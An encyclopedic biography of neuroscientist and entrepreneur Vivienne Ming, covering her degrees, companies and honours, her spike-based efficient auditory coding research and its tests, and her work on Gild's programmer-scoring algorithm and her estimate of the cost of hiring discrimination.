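# Vivienne Ming: career from computational neuroscience to Socos Labs

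## Education, posts and honours

Vivienne Ming (born 1971) is an American theoretical neuroscientist and entrepreneur who has built machine-learning systems for hiring, education and health. She began in university research, studying how the ear codes sound, and moved to Silicon Valley start-ups in 2008. She now heads Socos Labs in Berkeley, California, through which she works on research problems free of charge.

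Theoretical neuroscience, or computational neuroscience, is the study of the nervous system through mathematical and computational models. Bannai and Chuang (2025), in *The Redwood Center gets its twentieth ring*, divide the work into identifying a problem the brain has to solve and then working out how real neurons, circuits or brain regions could solve it. Machine learning, a branch of engineering that uses much of the same mathematics, covers methods by which a computer program fits its behaviour to data instead of following hand-written rules. People often move between the two fields. Bannai and Chuang report that most people who leave the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, the Berkeley group where Ming later worked, go into industry, some to AI companies and some to found start-ups.

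### Degrees

Ming first enrolled at the University of California, San Diego in 1989, according to Stackforce's *Vivienne Ming*, a recruiting site's copy of what appears to be her own career profile. Her time there went badly. Clark's *Convocation Keynote to Students*, which reports on a speech Ming gave at the university two decades later, says she left for the first time in 1995. The career profile lists her as a partner in Hardrive Productions, a low-budget film company, from 1994 to 1997, and then as general manager of a shellfish farm until 1999. Ming told Kalb (2026), in *Q&A with Vivienne Ming*, that she was also homeless for much of the decade, and that her second chance at university left her wanting a meaningful life more than the Nobel Prize once expected of her.

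She also told Kalb that she finished her entire undergraduate degree in 15 months while working on two research projects. The career profile lists two matching research assistantships, one in 1999 preparing picture- and word-naming materials for language experiments and one from January 2000 working on software for tracking faces and eyes.

Sources differ on the name of Ming's bachelor's degree. UC San Diego's *What Skills Do Humans Need to Become Robot Proof* lists a bachelor's in cognitive science, awarded in 2000. A press release from the recruiting-software company Gild, announcing her appointment there on 20 December 2012, lists a B.S. in cognitive neuroscience with honours. The career profile gives "Cognitive Science — Cognitive Neuroscience", so cognitive neuroscience was most likely a specialisation within the cognitive science degree.

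Ming dates her start in artificial intelligence to this period. She told Kalb that she earned a perfect grade in her first programming course and that the professor recommended her to the university's Machine Perception Lab. There she built her first model, a neural network that told real smiles from fake ones in photographs. (A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns from labelled examples by adjusting the strength of the connections until its output matches the labels.) Gild described her undergraduate work as an algorithm for reading facial expressions from video, which could be used to monitor attention for automated tutoring. Her Socos Labs page, *Dr. Vivienne Ming*, lists a 2003 conference paper on the automatic recognition of spontaneous facial actions, with her as fourth of five authors. Both sources support her account of working in this area, but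 neither confirms how well the smile network performed, and she gave Kalb no accuracy figure.

She went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2001 and took a master's degree in 2003 and a doctorate in 2006. Locklin's *A Not-So-Mad Scientist* (2021), written for the university, states that both are in psychology. Biographies that say "computational neuroscience" or "theoretical neuroscience" refer to her parallel training at the Center for the Neural Basis of Cognition, an interdisciplinary brain-research centre. Her thesis, *Efficient auditory coding*, shares its title with a 2006 paper in *Nature* that is listed under the surname Smith. She and Norma Chang, a fellow doctoral student who became her wife and business partner, later blended Smith and Chang into the surname Ming, according to The Advocate's *Vivienne Ming* (2013).

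Neuroprosthetics drew Ming to Pittsburgh. A neuroprosthesis is a device that replaces or supports a function of the nervous system, such as a cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. Ming wanted to go further and develop devices that would repair attention, memory or emotion in people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease or autism. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Revolutionary Potential* (2013), she said practical use was "many decades away". She also saw from Carnegie Learning, a university spin-off that sells research-based mathematics courses, that a company could grow out of learning research, and she credits it with greatly influencing her own educational technology.

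### Stanford, Berkeley and the Redwood Center

After her doctorate, Ming returned to California on a joint fellowship at Stanford's Center for Mind, Brain and Computation and the Redwood Center. According to the career profile, the Stanford part lasted from July 2006 to February 2008.

Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the handheld-computer company Palm, set up the Redwood Center as a private institute in Menlo Park in 2002 to develop theories of how the cerebral cortex processes sensory and motor signals. It was given to UC Berkeley in July 2005, a year before Ming arrived. The center describes itself as a group of theorists, many with backgrounds in physics, mathematics or computer science, who model perception, cognition, learning and motor function and help experimental laboratories design studies and analyse recordings.

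Bannai and Chuang describe a recent project by Chris Kymn and collaborators at Redwood on how the brain represents space. Some neurons in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, fire only when an animal is in a particular place; others nearby encode position on a grid. Experimenters had found both kinds without learning why a brain would represent space that way. Kymn and collaborators began by requiring a representation of space that could recombine familiar parts and use few resources. They arrived at a model that accounts for both kinds of cell and makes predictions for experimenters to test. In her research on hearing, Ming also reasons from an assumed goal to the code that would best meet it.

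After the fellowship, Ming stayed on as a visiting scholar, a title universities give to outside researchers who use their facilities and collaborate with their staff for a period. The position usually comes with no salary or faculty appointment, which makes it easy to combine with running companies. An old staff list on the Redwood Center's website includes her among the research scientists as a visiting scholar.

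Her time at Berkeley began in July 2006 and, according to her career profile, ended in January 2015. C2SV's *Vivienne L'Ecuyer Ming*, a conference biography from 2014, describes the post in the present tense, which fits those dates. Quartz's *Vivienne Ming* also describes her as a current visiting scholar, but it mentions her advising the Platypus Institute, a post that the same career profile says she took up only in May 2017. By October 2018, sparks & honey's *Dr. Vivienne Ming* (2018) uses the past tense for the Berkeley post. The Quartz biography probably reused old text, so January 2015 is the better end date, though it comes from her own profile and not from a university record.

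### Companies

Ming co-founded her first technology company, Augniscient, in September 2008. It modelled how and why people engage with online services, including social games. A company named Rabbit later acquired it. Ming left Augniscient in March 2011. That spring she founded Socos, an educational technology company, with Norma Ming and a former student, Engin Bumbacher.

From October 2011 to October 2012 she was chief scientist of Conga, a professional-networking start-up, where she designed the technology for matching people. She then served as chief scientist of Gild in San Francisco from November 2012 to October 2014. Gild called her both "Chief Data Scientist" and "Chief Scientist" in the same announcement, and by 2014 she was also described as vice-president of research and insight. The end date is slightly uncertain, since Janet Jay, writing for Carnegie Mellon University in January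 2015, still described her as holding the post.

Socos Labs followed in about 2016, based on Locklin's statement in March 2021 that the Mings had been doing this work for five years. The career profile lists Socos Labs as starting in April 2011, which appears to include the earlier Socos. In September 2020 Ming co-founded Dionysus Digital Health, a company that applies machine learning to health. She founded The Human Trust, a non-profit data trust, in June 2023 and led it until November 2025. She has been a visiting professor at UCL's Global Business School for Health in London since July 2024, and chief scientist of the Possibility Institute, which she also co-founded, since November 2025.

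Biographies differ on the number of Ming's companies. The Advocate counted three in 2013. Her Socos Labs page calls Socos Labs her "fifth company", and Milken Institute's *Vivienne Ming* gives the same figure. Milken Institute's *Dr. Vivienne Ming* lists six companies she founded and two others where she was chief scientist. RFK Human Rights' *Vivienne Ming* lists eight founded and two others as chief scientist, and INSEAD's *Vivienne Ming* gives "more than a dozen".

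The number of ventures credited to her grew partly because she kept founding them, but the named ventures still fall short of the highest figure. She has a clear founding role in six: Augniscient, Socos, Socos Labs, Dionysus, The Human Trust and the Possibility Institute. Conga is doubtful because The Advocate credits her with founding it, while her career profile lists her only as its chief scientist. If the profile is right, Conga is almost certainly the second of the "two others", after Gild. Including both Conga and her 1990s film company brings the total to eight. Any higher figure depends on companies that none of these biographies name.

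### Boards and advisory posts

Ming's longest board connection is with StartOut, a non-profit network for LGBT entrepreneurs. Ming, who is transgender, had been involved since it began, according to The Advocate, and by her own account she led its board and its research. Clark reported in 2016 that Ming had helped to assemble a list of LGBT entrepreneurs over ten years, with their companies' earnings, the jobs they created and where the founders came from. She found that founders who had moved from less inclusive to more inclusive places created three million jobs. Clark did not explain how Ming counted the jobs or judged a place inclusive, so the figure is hard to assess.

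The dates below come from the career profile in Stackforce. All of these posts have ended.

| Organisation | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| StartOut | Board leader, later chair emeritus | January 2014 – December 2022 |
| Emozia | Board member and chief science adviser | January 2014 – May 2017 |
| Credit Suisse | Advisory board, New Markets team | October 2014 – April 2016 |
| Bayes Impact | Adviser | January 2015 – May 2017 |
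| Palm Center | Board member | May 2015 – January 2023 |
| Shiftgig | Chief science adviser | May 2015 – May 2019 |
| Cornerstone Capital | Science adviser | June 2015 – May 2019 |
| Engender | Board member | September 2015 – August 2018 |

She also taught at Singularity University from 2015 to 2019 and advised California's Office of the Small Business Advocate from January 2023 to August 2025. A few posts are undated, including an advisory role at Retrace (Aspen Ideas' *Vivienne Ming*) and a seat on the board of the Bay Area Rainbow Daycamp (World Economic Forum's *Vivienne Ming*).

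As of spring 2026, Ming sat on the boards of Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights (since December 2021) and Optoceutics (since August 2019). She also advised Open for Business and Venture Studio from Crisis, and had chaired the advisory board of the Neurotech Collider Lab since November 2023.

### Honours

Ming's main honours come from news and business organisations rather than scientific societies, and are mostly for her work as an entrepreneur and public figure. *Inc.* magazine named her one of its 10 Women to Watch in Tech in 2013, soon after she joined Gild. The *San Francisco Business Times* included her in its list of influential women in April 2016. On 19 September that year, she gave the keynote at UC San Diego's convocation, the ceremony that welcomes new students, and spoke mainly about having failed at the same university.

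Of Ming's honours, the 2017 *Financial Times* list of the hundred leading LGBT+ executives has the clearest selection method. The newspaper compiled it with OUTstanding, a professional network for LGBT executives and their allies. A panel scored nominees on their work for LGBT people inside the workplace, their work for them outside it, their seniority and influence, and their business achievements. Verdict, a business news site, printed the top ten, in which Alan Joyce of the airline Qantas came first and Ming, listed as managing partner of Socos LLC, came fifth. Her place therefore reflects advocacy at least as much as commercial success. Out Leadership (2017), another business network, also recorded her inclusion.

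The BBC named her one of its 100 Women the same year. INSEAD's biography lists *Forbes* magazine's "50 Over 50", without a year, and her Socos Labs page lists two more undated awards: a Berkeley Visionary award, and an Apollo Project Award from the Interlaw Diversity Forum and the *Financial Times*.

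## Research on how hearing codes sound

In her research on hearing, Ming tries to explain why the ear's signals to the brain take the form they do. She began this work with Michael Lewicki, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, while she was a doctoral student there. Her papers from 2004 to 2006 appear under the name Evan Smith.

The cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, turns vibrations into spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal. The spikes travel to the brain along the auditory nerve. Each nerve fibre acts as a filter that responds to a narrow range of frequencies, and this range is generally wider for fibres tuned to higher frequencies. Physiologists had measured these filters in detail, but their measurements did not explain why the filters would have evolved this way.

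### Efficient coding

One possible explanation is efficient coding, the hypothesis that the senses encode as much information about natural signals as possible while using as few resources as possible. Spikes use energy, so an efficient code uses few of them.

The most efficient code depends on the signals it has to carry. DeWeese and Zador (2006), in *Efficiency measures*, give the example of a person who must describe musical instruments using only four words. "Guitar", "bass", "drums" and "keyboard" might suit a rock band, but "woodwind", "brass", "percussion" and "string" would work better for an orchestra. If the hypothesis is right, a researcher should be able to compute the most efficient code for a collection of natural sounds and get filters like the ear's without using any measurements of the ear.

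In 2002, Lewicki cut recordings into short blocks of equal length and applied independent component analysis, which looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. The resulting filters had roughly the right frequency tuning, but the approach could not explain how the ear represents timing.

Smith and Lewicki (2004), in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, traced the problem to dividing sound into blocks, which the ear does not do. A sudden sound such as a click can begin anywhere, so a block boundary may cut it in two. The method also assumes that a sound's structure stays the same over time, which is a poor description of a click. Because each filter has a fixed position within the block, the method has to learn near-copies of the same short filter to cover different positions.

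### The spike-code model

Smith and Lewicki replaced the blocks with events that can start at any moment:

x(t) = Σ_m Σ_i s_i^m φ_m(t − τ_i^m) + ε(t)

Here x(t) is the sound wave at time t. Each φ_m is a kernel, a short waveform used as a template. The i-th copy of kernel m occurs at time τ_i^m with amplitude s_i^m. The part of the sound not captured by the kernels is ε(t), which is modeled as noise. Kernels can have any shape or length.

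Carnegie Mellon's press release, which Innovations Report reprinted as *Scientists show brain uses optimal code for sound*, compares the result to a player-piano roll, which stores music as a list of notes and the times to play them. Smith and Lewicki call each event a spike, though real spikes have a fixed size. They interpret each event's amplitude as the activity of a small group of nerve fibres.

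To encode a sound, the model has to find the right kernels, times and amplitudes. Smith and Lewicki used an existing algorithm called matching pursuit:

1. Slide every kernel along the sound. At each position, multiply the kernel by the sound sample by sample and add up the results. This sum, the inner product, is large where the kernel fits well.
2. Pick the kernel and position with the largest inner product. Record the kernel, the time and the inner product, which becomes the amplitude.
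3. Subtract that kernel, scaled by its amplitude, from the sound.
4. Repeat with what is left until the largest inner product falls below a threshold.

A 10-millisecond sound sampled 16,000 times a second has 160 samples. It might consist of kernel A starting at sample 20 with amplitude 3, kernel B starting at sample 100 with amplitude 1, and faint noise. If the kernels do not overlap and each has unit norm (its squared values add up to 1), the energy of the sound (the sum of its squared samples) is about 3² + 1² = 10.

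On the first pass, the best fit is A at sample 20, with an inner product of about 3. The algorithm records (A, 20, 3) and subtracts it, which leaves an energy of about 1. On the second pass, it records (B, 100, 1). Only noise then remains, so the algorithm stops. Two events of three numbers each now describe 160 samples. If the same sound arrives five samples later, only the times in the two events change. A block boundary at sample 110, by contrast, would cut through B.

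Real sounds are harder to encode because kernels overlap and matching pursuit chooses the best single fit at each step, which may not lead to the best overall combination. Zhang's (2018) university lecture slides, *Efficient auditory coding*, show an example in which 60 spikes encode 400 samples. Each spike takes three numbers, so the code uses 180 numbers, 55% fewer than the original 400.

The model also learns the kernels. They start as random noise, and after each encoding the algorithm changes kernel m in proportion to

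Σ_i s_i^m [x − x̂]_{τ_i^m}

where x̂ is the sound rebuilt from the recorded events. The bracket is the leftover sound in the stretch covered by the i-th copy of the kernel. Each kernel therefore moves towards whatever it failed to capture in the places where it was used, and its loudest uses count most. If the sounds that A fits usually have a longer tail than A does, the tail keeps turning up in the leftovers and A gradually acquires it. The algorithm then lengthens the kernel if its ends carry energy or trims it if they are nearly silent, rescales it to unit norm, and moves on to the next recording. Under the assumption of Gaussian noise, these steps make the recordings more probable under the model, which amounts to reducing the squared error of the reconstruction.

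Smith and Lewicki's model is a theory of what the ear's code achieves and does not specify how the ear produces it. They did not propose that the ear runs matching pursuit. They wrote that no known biologically plausible algorithm solved the encoding problem well, although they thought biological mechanisms could solve it approximately.

### Comparison with the auditory nerve

For the 2004 paper, Smith and Lewicki trained 30 kernels on TIMIT, a standard collection of American English sentences. The kernels became short oscillations with a sharp start and a gradual decay, which is also the shape of the filters in the auditory nerve.

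The physiological filters came from cats. Experimenters play random noise to an animal, record the spikes of one nerve fibre, and average the stretches of noise that came just before each spike. The average approximates the waveform the fibre responds to. Of the 30 learned kernels, 25 had a correlation above 0.8 with a cat filter, and the other five were above 0.5.

These correlations somewhat overstate the match, because Smith and Lewicki picked the most similar cat filter for each kernel and lined up the two waves by hand. The comparison across the whole set is stronger evidence. Kernels with higher central frequencies also had wider bandwidths, and this relationship closely followed the one in the cat nerve, even though the training used no data from cats.

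Smith and Lewicki also measured how many bits the code needed, using a method from their companion paper *Efficient coding of time-relative structure using spikes* (2005). They rounded the amplitudes and the gaps between spikes to different levels of precision and checked how well they could rebuild the speech. They compared the spike code with a Fourier code, which builds sound from steady tones, and a wavelet code, which builds it from a fixed family of short waves. Between 10 and 20 kilobits per second, the learned spike code had about twice the fidelity of either. Above 60 kilobits per second, the other two codes were much better. Smith and Lewicki suggested that their kernels, trained with a fairly high threshold, were poorly adapted to the faintest parts of the sound.

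Most of the advantage at low bit rates came from the event format. A spike code using gammatones, which are standard mathematical approximations of cochlear filters, did almost as well as one using learned kernels, although learning the kernels helped more with music.

Engineers have since used the model in encoders intended for hardware. *Neuromorphic Auditory Perception by Neural Spiketrum* (2023) uses the same equation and a version of matching pursuit to turn sound into spikes. *Application based Evaluation of an Efficient Spike-Encoder, "Spiketrum"* (2024) applies a related encoder to electrical recordings of the heart. With the same number of spikes, ten learned kernels reproduced the heartbeats more accurately than 40 gammatones. Gammatones were designed for hearing, so learned kernels could improve on them more for heartbeats than for speech.

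*Efficient auditory coding* (Smith and Lewicki, 2006), published in *Nature*, extended the work from speech to other natural sounds. Smith and Lewicki trained kernels on animal calls, brief environmental sounds such as cracking twigs, and continuous ones such as rain. According to the press release, the researchers walked through the woods to record branches and leaves. The kernels again resembled cat filters, and training from different random starting points gave similar results, according to Zhang's slides.

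The mixture of sounds mattered a great deal because animal calls, which are long and harmonic, favour filters that are precise in frequency, while cracks and snaps favour filters that are precise in time. Ming and two colleagues at Berkeley later pointed out that the best match came from one particular combination. Nobody knows the exact mix of sounds in which mammalian hearing evolved, so the researchers had some freedom to find proportions that worked.

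Features learned from speech alone matched the cat filters equally well, with no mixture of sounds to adjust. Cats' ears did not evolve to hear human speech, so Smith and Lewicki suggested that speech had adapted to the hearing mammals already had. They wrote cautiously that the auditory code "might approach an information theoretic optimum". The press release went further, stating that the learned features "corresponded exactly" to the patterns in auditory nerves. The correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 and above in the earlier paper do not support that claim.

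### Cochlear implants

A cochlear implant uses a set of filters, called a filterbank, to divide sound into a few frequency bands, and the strength of each band controls an electrode in the cochlea. In her doctoral thesis, *Efficient auditory coding*, Ming proposed using machine learning to design the filterbank from the statistics of speech. She and Lori Holt, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, published the experiments as *Efficient coding in human auditory perception* (2009).

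Ming and Holt tested the idea with a vocoder, a program that simulates some features of hearing with a cochlear implant. It splits speech into frequency bands, measures how the loudness of each band changes, and varies the loudness of matching bands of noise in the same way. Listeners hear a harsh whisper that keeps the rhythm of speech but loses most of its detail. They compared speech split by the learned filters with speech split by standard filters, which follow the cochlea's frequency layout.

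In two experiments, listeners recognised both continuous speech and isolated syllables significantly more accurately with the learned filters. This is compatible with the claim that the cochlea is already efficient. The cochlea supplies thousands of nerve fibres, whereas an implant has only a few channels, and the best set of a few filters need not be a subset of the best set of several thousand.

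The advantage was particularly clear for transients, the short, abrupt sounds in speech. That fits the theory's emphasis on timing.

Machine learning designed the filters, which helped listeners with normal hearing recognise simulated cochlear implant speech more accurately. Ming has since said that she used AI to improve cochlear implants, but the experiments did not test the filters in people who had them.

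The simulation also leaves out things that matter in a real implant. *A model-based analysis of modulation masking effects on vocoded speech intelligibility* describes vocoders as approximating key aspects of implant hearing, including the loss of fine detail in frequency and timing, and notes that different types of vocoder can affect intelligibility differently. Ming and Holt did not model electrode placement. In an implant, each band goes to a particular place in the cochlea, where the nerve fibres normally carry a particular range of frequencies, so new bands could send sounds to the wrong places. Users accustomed to hearing speech through their existing filters would also have to relearn it.

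Neither the thesis nor the 2009 paper reports a test with implant users, and nobody appears to have published one since. The evidence supports a promising design method for implants but does not establish that any patient heard better because of it. In 2006, Lewicki said only that researchers "could quite possibly design implants" that made speech more intelligible.

### From the nerve to the midbrain

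CERN's *Ming, Vivienne* describes her research at Berkeley as "cognitive neuroprosthetics", but her published work on hearing from that period was still theoretical. In *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus* (2012), Carlson, Ming and DeWeese asked whether efficient coding could also explain neurons beyond the auditory nerve. The inferior colliculus is a hearing centre in the midbrain whose neurons respond to patterns of frequency that change over time. A neuron's preferred pattern is called its receptive field.

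Carlson and colleagues converted speech into spectrograms, which show the power at each frequency over time, and cut them into 216-millisecond segments. They then trained a network to represent each segment with as few active model neurons as possible. After training, some model neurons responded to stacks of harmonics, others to the onset of a sound or to the resonances of the vocal tract. The most active ones had a checkerboard pattern, in which neighbouring patches of time and frequency alternately excited and suppressed them. Experimenters had found similar patterns in the inferior colliculus, but earlier models had not predicted them.

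Larger networks, with up to four times as many model neurons as input dimensions, learned more varied and complex patterns. When Carlson and colleagues replaced the spectrogram with a more realistic simulation of the cochlea, the patterns were generally smoother and simpler, although larger networks again produced more complex ones. The spectrogram therefore produced the richest match to the midbrain.

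### Tests with other languages and recordings

The claim that speech suits mammalian hearing was at first based only on American English. Stilp and Assgari (2015), in *Languages across the world are efficiently coded by the auditory system*, objected that American English has about 40 of the more than 800 speech sounds found across the world's languages. They analysed fifteen other languages, including Mandarin Chinese, Xhosa and Tahitian, and measured how sharply the best filters were tuned at different frequencies. Sharpness varied with frequency in broadly the same way as in the cat's auditory nerve.

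The match was not perfect. Swedish had a noticeably steeper relationship than the other languages, and the filters for several languages were sharper than the cat's. Stilp and Assgari pointed to studies suggesting that human hearing is more sharply tuned than a cat's, though researchers dispute this. Five of the languages, including Swedish, had only one speaker, so their filters may fit that person's voice better than the language. Mandarin, with 87 speakers, and Xhosa, with 11, provide stronger evidence, and both fitted the general pattern.

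Guevara Erra and Gervain (2016), in *The Efficient Coding of Speech*, looked instead for differences between languages. They compared Dutch, English, Japanese, Marathi, Polish, Spanish and Turkish, using four female speakers for each. They asked whether the best filters depended on rhythm, which reflects the balance of vowels and consonants, or on the types of consonant a language uses. Consonant types proved particularly important. A stop such as "t" is abrupt and favours precise timing, while a nasal such as "n" favours precise frequency. The two studies are compatible because languages can share a broad pattern that suits mammalian hearing and still differ in the details of their best codes.

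Deloche (2020), in *Fine-grained statistical structure of speech*, returned to American English and found that the best balance between timing and frequency precision changes even within a single speech sound. The burst that releases a "p" or "t" calls for more precise timing than the opening phase that follows it. His results also suggest that an efficient ear should become less selective about frequency as sounds get louder, as the cochlea does. Smith and Lewicki's model doesn't capture this change because its kernels keep the same shape at every volume.

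All of these language studies analysed short, fixed segments of sound. They tested whether speech in general has the statistics that the theory requires, but none of them trained the spike code itself on another language.

Recording conditions pose a harder problem for the theory. In *Revisiting efficient coding of natural sounds in the environment* (2018), Terashima and Furukawa repeated Lewicki's 2002 analysis with clean recordings of voices and found the same match to the auditory nerve. When they used voices recorded in natural surroundings, the best filters became much sharper than those in the nerve. Adding simulated echoes to clean recordings produced the same mismatch.

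Under efficient coding, the ear has adapted to the sounds that reach it, which usually include echoes. More realistic recordings made the match worse, when they should have improved it. Terashima and Furukawa suggest that the ear's filters may instead be optimised for the tasks an animal has to perform. For example, an animal that needs to recognise a voice may do better with filters that ignore echoes than with filters that encode them efficiently. Their experiment used block-based analysis, so the spike code might still handle echoes better.

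Neurons also adjust to what they are currently hearing. *Understanding Auditory Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields and Their Changes with Input Statistics* (2011) argues that existing models of the auditory nerve, including spike-based ones, cannot explain why receptive fields change with the set of sounds an animal hears. The principle of efficient coding can accommodate such changes. DeWeese and Zador described a second paper in the same issue of *Nature*, by Sharpee and colleagues, in which cortical neurons adapted over seconds or minutes to convey more information about their input. Smith and Lewicki's kernels stay fixed after training, so they can describe only the slower adaptation of hearing over evolution or development.

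## Gild and the attempt to predict who can do a job

Ming's paper on the midbrain came out in 2012, and at the end of that year she moved into recruiting. Gild, a San Francisco company launched in 2011, sold software that helped employers find programmers and estimate how good they were. Gild announced that she would lead data mining and algorithm development for its main product, Gild Source, to widen its reach and make it more precise.

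Gild argued that employers looked at the wrong things when hiring. In *How Gild aims to turn tech hiring on its head*, DuBois (2012) reports that its chief executive, Sheeroy Desai, complained that employers overlooked good programmers without impressive degrees. Ming agreed, partly because she had noticed people treating her differently after her gender transition.

### How the score worked

Luca Bonmassar, one of Gild's founders, built the first version of its rating program before Ming arrived. The program identified each person's contribution to shared open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and rated it. According to DuBois, code scored higher if it was short and simple, well documented, reused by other people or accepted into a major project such as Linux.

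Most programmers publish no code. Ming told the Berkeley radio station KALX that Gild could evaluate "hundreds of thousands" of people this way, out of roughly 4 million in its database. For everyone else it had to predict skill from indirect evidence. A 2013 article in *The Atlantic*, reposted on Steemit as *They're Watching You at Work*, describes the method:

1. Rate the code of programmers who have published some.
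2. Collect other traces of programmers online, such as their answers on the advice forum Stack Overflow and their language on LinkedIn and Twitter.
3. Find the words and habits that go with highly rated code, or with good jobs at prestigious companies.
4. Use those patterns to score programmers who have published no code.

Some of the patterns are easy to explain. In Silicon Valley Watcher's *Gild Says Algorithms Can Lift People Out Of Poverty*, Ming gives the example of a programmer who tweets "I love celery". The tweet probably refers to Celery, a tool for the programming language Python, and someone who uses it is likely to know several related tools. She told KALX that the algorithm marked people down for writing "C/C++" on a résumé, because C and C++ are different languages and the best programmers in either did not describe themselves that way.

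Other patterns had no obvious explanation. Ming told *The Atlantic* that visiting a particular Japanese manga site was a solid predictor of good coding. She did not think the comics improved anyone's programming, and said that visiting the site raised a score only slightly, and only while the correlation lasted.

According to a 2013 *New York Times* report reprinted by NDTV, Gild's algorithm turned thousands of pieces of information into about 300 larger variables. These included a person's projects, the sites they used, the skills they listed on LinkedIn, and their university and its ranking that year. Ming wanted to balance credentials like the university with other evidence rather than ignore them. "Let's put everything in and let the data speak for itself," she said.

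Reports of the system's size vary. The *Times* gives 7 million ranked programmers, while Ming told *The Atlantic* 6 million. She told KALX that Gild used 50,000 features, which reduced to about a hundred independent dimensions. Two later accounts of her work, MIT Sloan's *Facing down employment discrimination with an algorithm* and Anderson's *This is the cost of not being a straight man* (2016), give 55,000. The 50,000 and 55,000 figures are compatible with the 300 variables if they count the raw inputs. Ming's own article in HR Magazine, *The hidden tax on being different*, gives the largest figure, 122 million, which counts profiles of professionals in general.

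Step three has a weakness. If the model learns partly from people who already have good jobs at prestigious companies, it learns partly from the hiring decisions Gild wanted to correct. Programmers whom those companies wrongly rejected would be missing from these examples of success.

### Jade Dominguez

Gild's best-known example was one of its own employees, Jade Dominguez. He had an unremarkable school record and no degree, and had taught himself to program because his T-shirt business needed a website. In 2012 Gild could not match the salaries of larger companies in San Francisco, so Bonmassar used the algorithm to search Southern California, found Dominguez and invited him to an interview. The company hired him at about $115,000 a year.

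Accounts of his ranking differ. The *Times* reported that he had the highest programming score in Southern California, a perfect 100. Ming told KALX that he had a perfect score in a search for the best front-end developer in Los Angeles (front-end developers build the part of a website users see). At MIT Sloan she called him the "second best Ruby developer in Los Angeles" (Ruby is a programming language). He could have ranked first overall and second in Ruby, but none of the accounts gives this explanation.

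DuBois reported the hire in July 2012, five months before Gild announced Ming's appointment, so the credit for finding Dominguez belongs to Bonmassar's system. His record was also unusually visible, as 1,267 other developers had reused one of his programs, according to the *Times*. His case supports rating programmers by their public code, but it is little evidence of Gild's ability to recognise a good programmer who had published none.

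Even for public code, one hire cannot validate the method. Gild chose which case to publicise, and nobody knows how its other high scorers would have done in the same job. Even if 70 of 100 high scorers succeeded, the score would be useful only if people hired in the usual way would have succeeded less often. Ming was fairly careful on this point. Eight months after Dominguez joined Gild, she said that things were going well but "could get tougher later on", while Desai called him talented but said he sometimes struggled in a structured environment.

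### Objections from customers and researchers

The most serious problem was that Gild lacked data on what happened after a hire. Susan Etlinger, a data-industry analyst, told the *Times* that "the big hole is actual outcomes". Desai had already admitted to DuBois that he did not know how many people had found jobs through Gild, because the software did not track what employers did next. Without that information, Gild could check its predictions against other measures of coding skill but not against performance at work.

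Gild's salespeople told *The Atlantic*'s parent company, which was considering the product, that no programmer with a score above 75 had ever failed a client's coding test. The claim would be more informative if it included how many people were tested and what share of lower scorers passed. A coding test cannot show whether someone will work well with colleagues.

Evolv, another San Francisco company, had better evidence. It designed hiring tests for hourly jobs and compared applicants' answers with their later performance. *The Atlantic* reports that when Xerox adopted Evolv's test for call centres, staff turnover fell by 20% in the pilot. Such tests are easier to check in call centres, which hire many people for similar jobs and can measure results. Nancy Rothbard, a management professor, told Knowledge at Wharton that algorithmic hiring suits jobs with clear measures of performance, and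 that it needs testing and follow-up.

Sean Gourley, co-founder of the data company Quid, objected that "you measure what you can measure" and undervalue things like charisma. Ming's answer was to have the computer lead the search and filter candidates, while keeping human judgement as part of the decision. This only partly answers Gourley's objection, because a recruiter never meets the people the filter removes.

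David Lewin, a human resources expert at UCLA, thought a referral from a trusted employee was the most proven way to predict whether someone would do well. Employees know the workplace, and they risk their own reputation when they recommend someone. Ming said on KALX that the easiest way into Google was to be good, attend Stanford and know people who already worked there. Her remark suggests she would reply to Lewin that referrals may predict performance well and still exclude capable people who lack the right friends.

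Gild also scored people without asking them. Programmers could opt out, but DuBois noted that many of the million or more it then ranked might not know about the ranking. Dominguez asked about privacy at his interview, and accepted the company's reply that it used only public information. That reply addresses how Gild got the data, but programmers who did not know they had a score could hardly correct a mistake in it.

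Ming addressed the risk that people would game the score, telling KALX that the algorithm gave less weight to older information and would adapt as behaviour changed.

By 2013 Facebook, Amazon, Walmart, Google and Twitter were testing or using Gild's technology. The payments company Square was also a customer. The software had found some prospects for Square but had not led directly to a hire. Bryan Power, who ran recruiting at Square, told the *Times* that the general programming score was not specific enough for its jobs. He still thought the approach was promising and was discussing changes to the model with Gild. After the *Times* report, Ming told KALX that Gild weighted its variables slightly differently for different companies.

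In April 2014, Gild (2014) announced that it had bought Distill's technology for scheduling and running interviews. A year later, after Ming had left, Gild launched a platform for hiring in all industries, according to insideHPC's *Gild Employes Data Science for Smart End-to-End Hiring Success Platform* (2015). The asset manager Citadel later bought the company. Motu Novu, which had Gild as a client, announced the purchase in *Citadel acquired Gild* without giving a date or price.

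### The tax on being different

Ming also used Gild's data to study discrimination. She wanted to estimate the monetary cost of the extra schooling and experience that members of disadvantaged groups need because of bias, along with the earnings they lose to it. She called this cost the "tax on being different".

She took the idea from José Zamora, a job-seeker in Los Angeles. Zamora said he sent out 50 to 100 résumés a day without replies, then changed his first name to Joe and had a full inbox a week later, according to HuffPost. He described himself as a salesman in BuzzFeed News' *Meet José Zamora, The Man Who Changed His Name To Joe*. His story is one man's recollection, and he did not send matching applications under both names at the same time.

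Economists have run that experiment with other names. *The Atlantic* describes a 2004 study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar fictitious résumés with typically white or typically black names. To get the same number of replies, they had to send 50 percent more résumés with black names or add eight years of relevant experience to them.

Ming used Gild's profiles of working professionals in the United States and Canada instead of sending out résumés. She found 151,604 men named Joe and 103,011 named José. Joes were four times as likely as Josés to reach a company's top management. To compare people doing similar work, she narrowed the sample to software developers, which left more than 7,000 Joes and nearly 5,000 Josés. She then calculated each man's probability of promotion from software engineer to senior software engineer, using Gild's score to control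 for the quality of his work.

Her description amounts to looking for the degree d at which

P(promotion | José, degree d, quality q) = P(promotion | Joe, no degree, quality q)

She found that d was a master's degree or higher, about six more years of education. The tax is then roughly

six years × (annual tuition + annual earnings given up)

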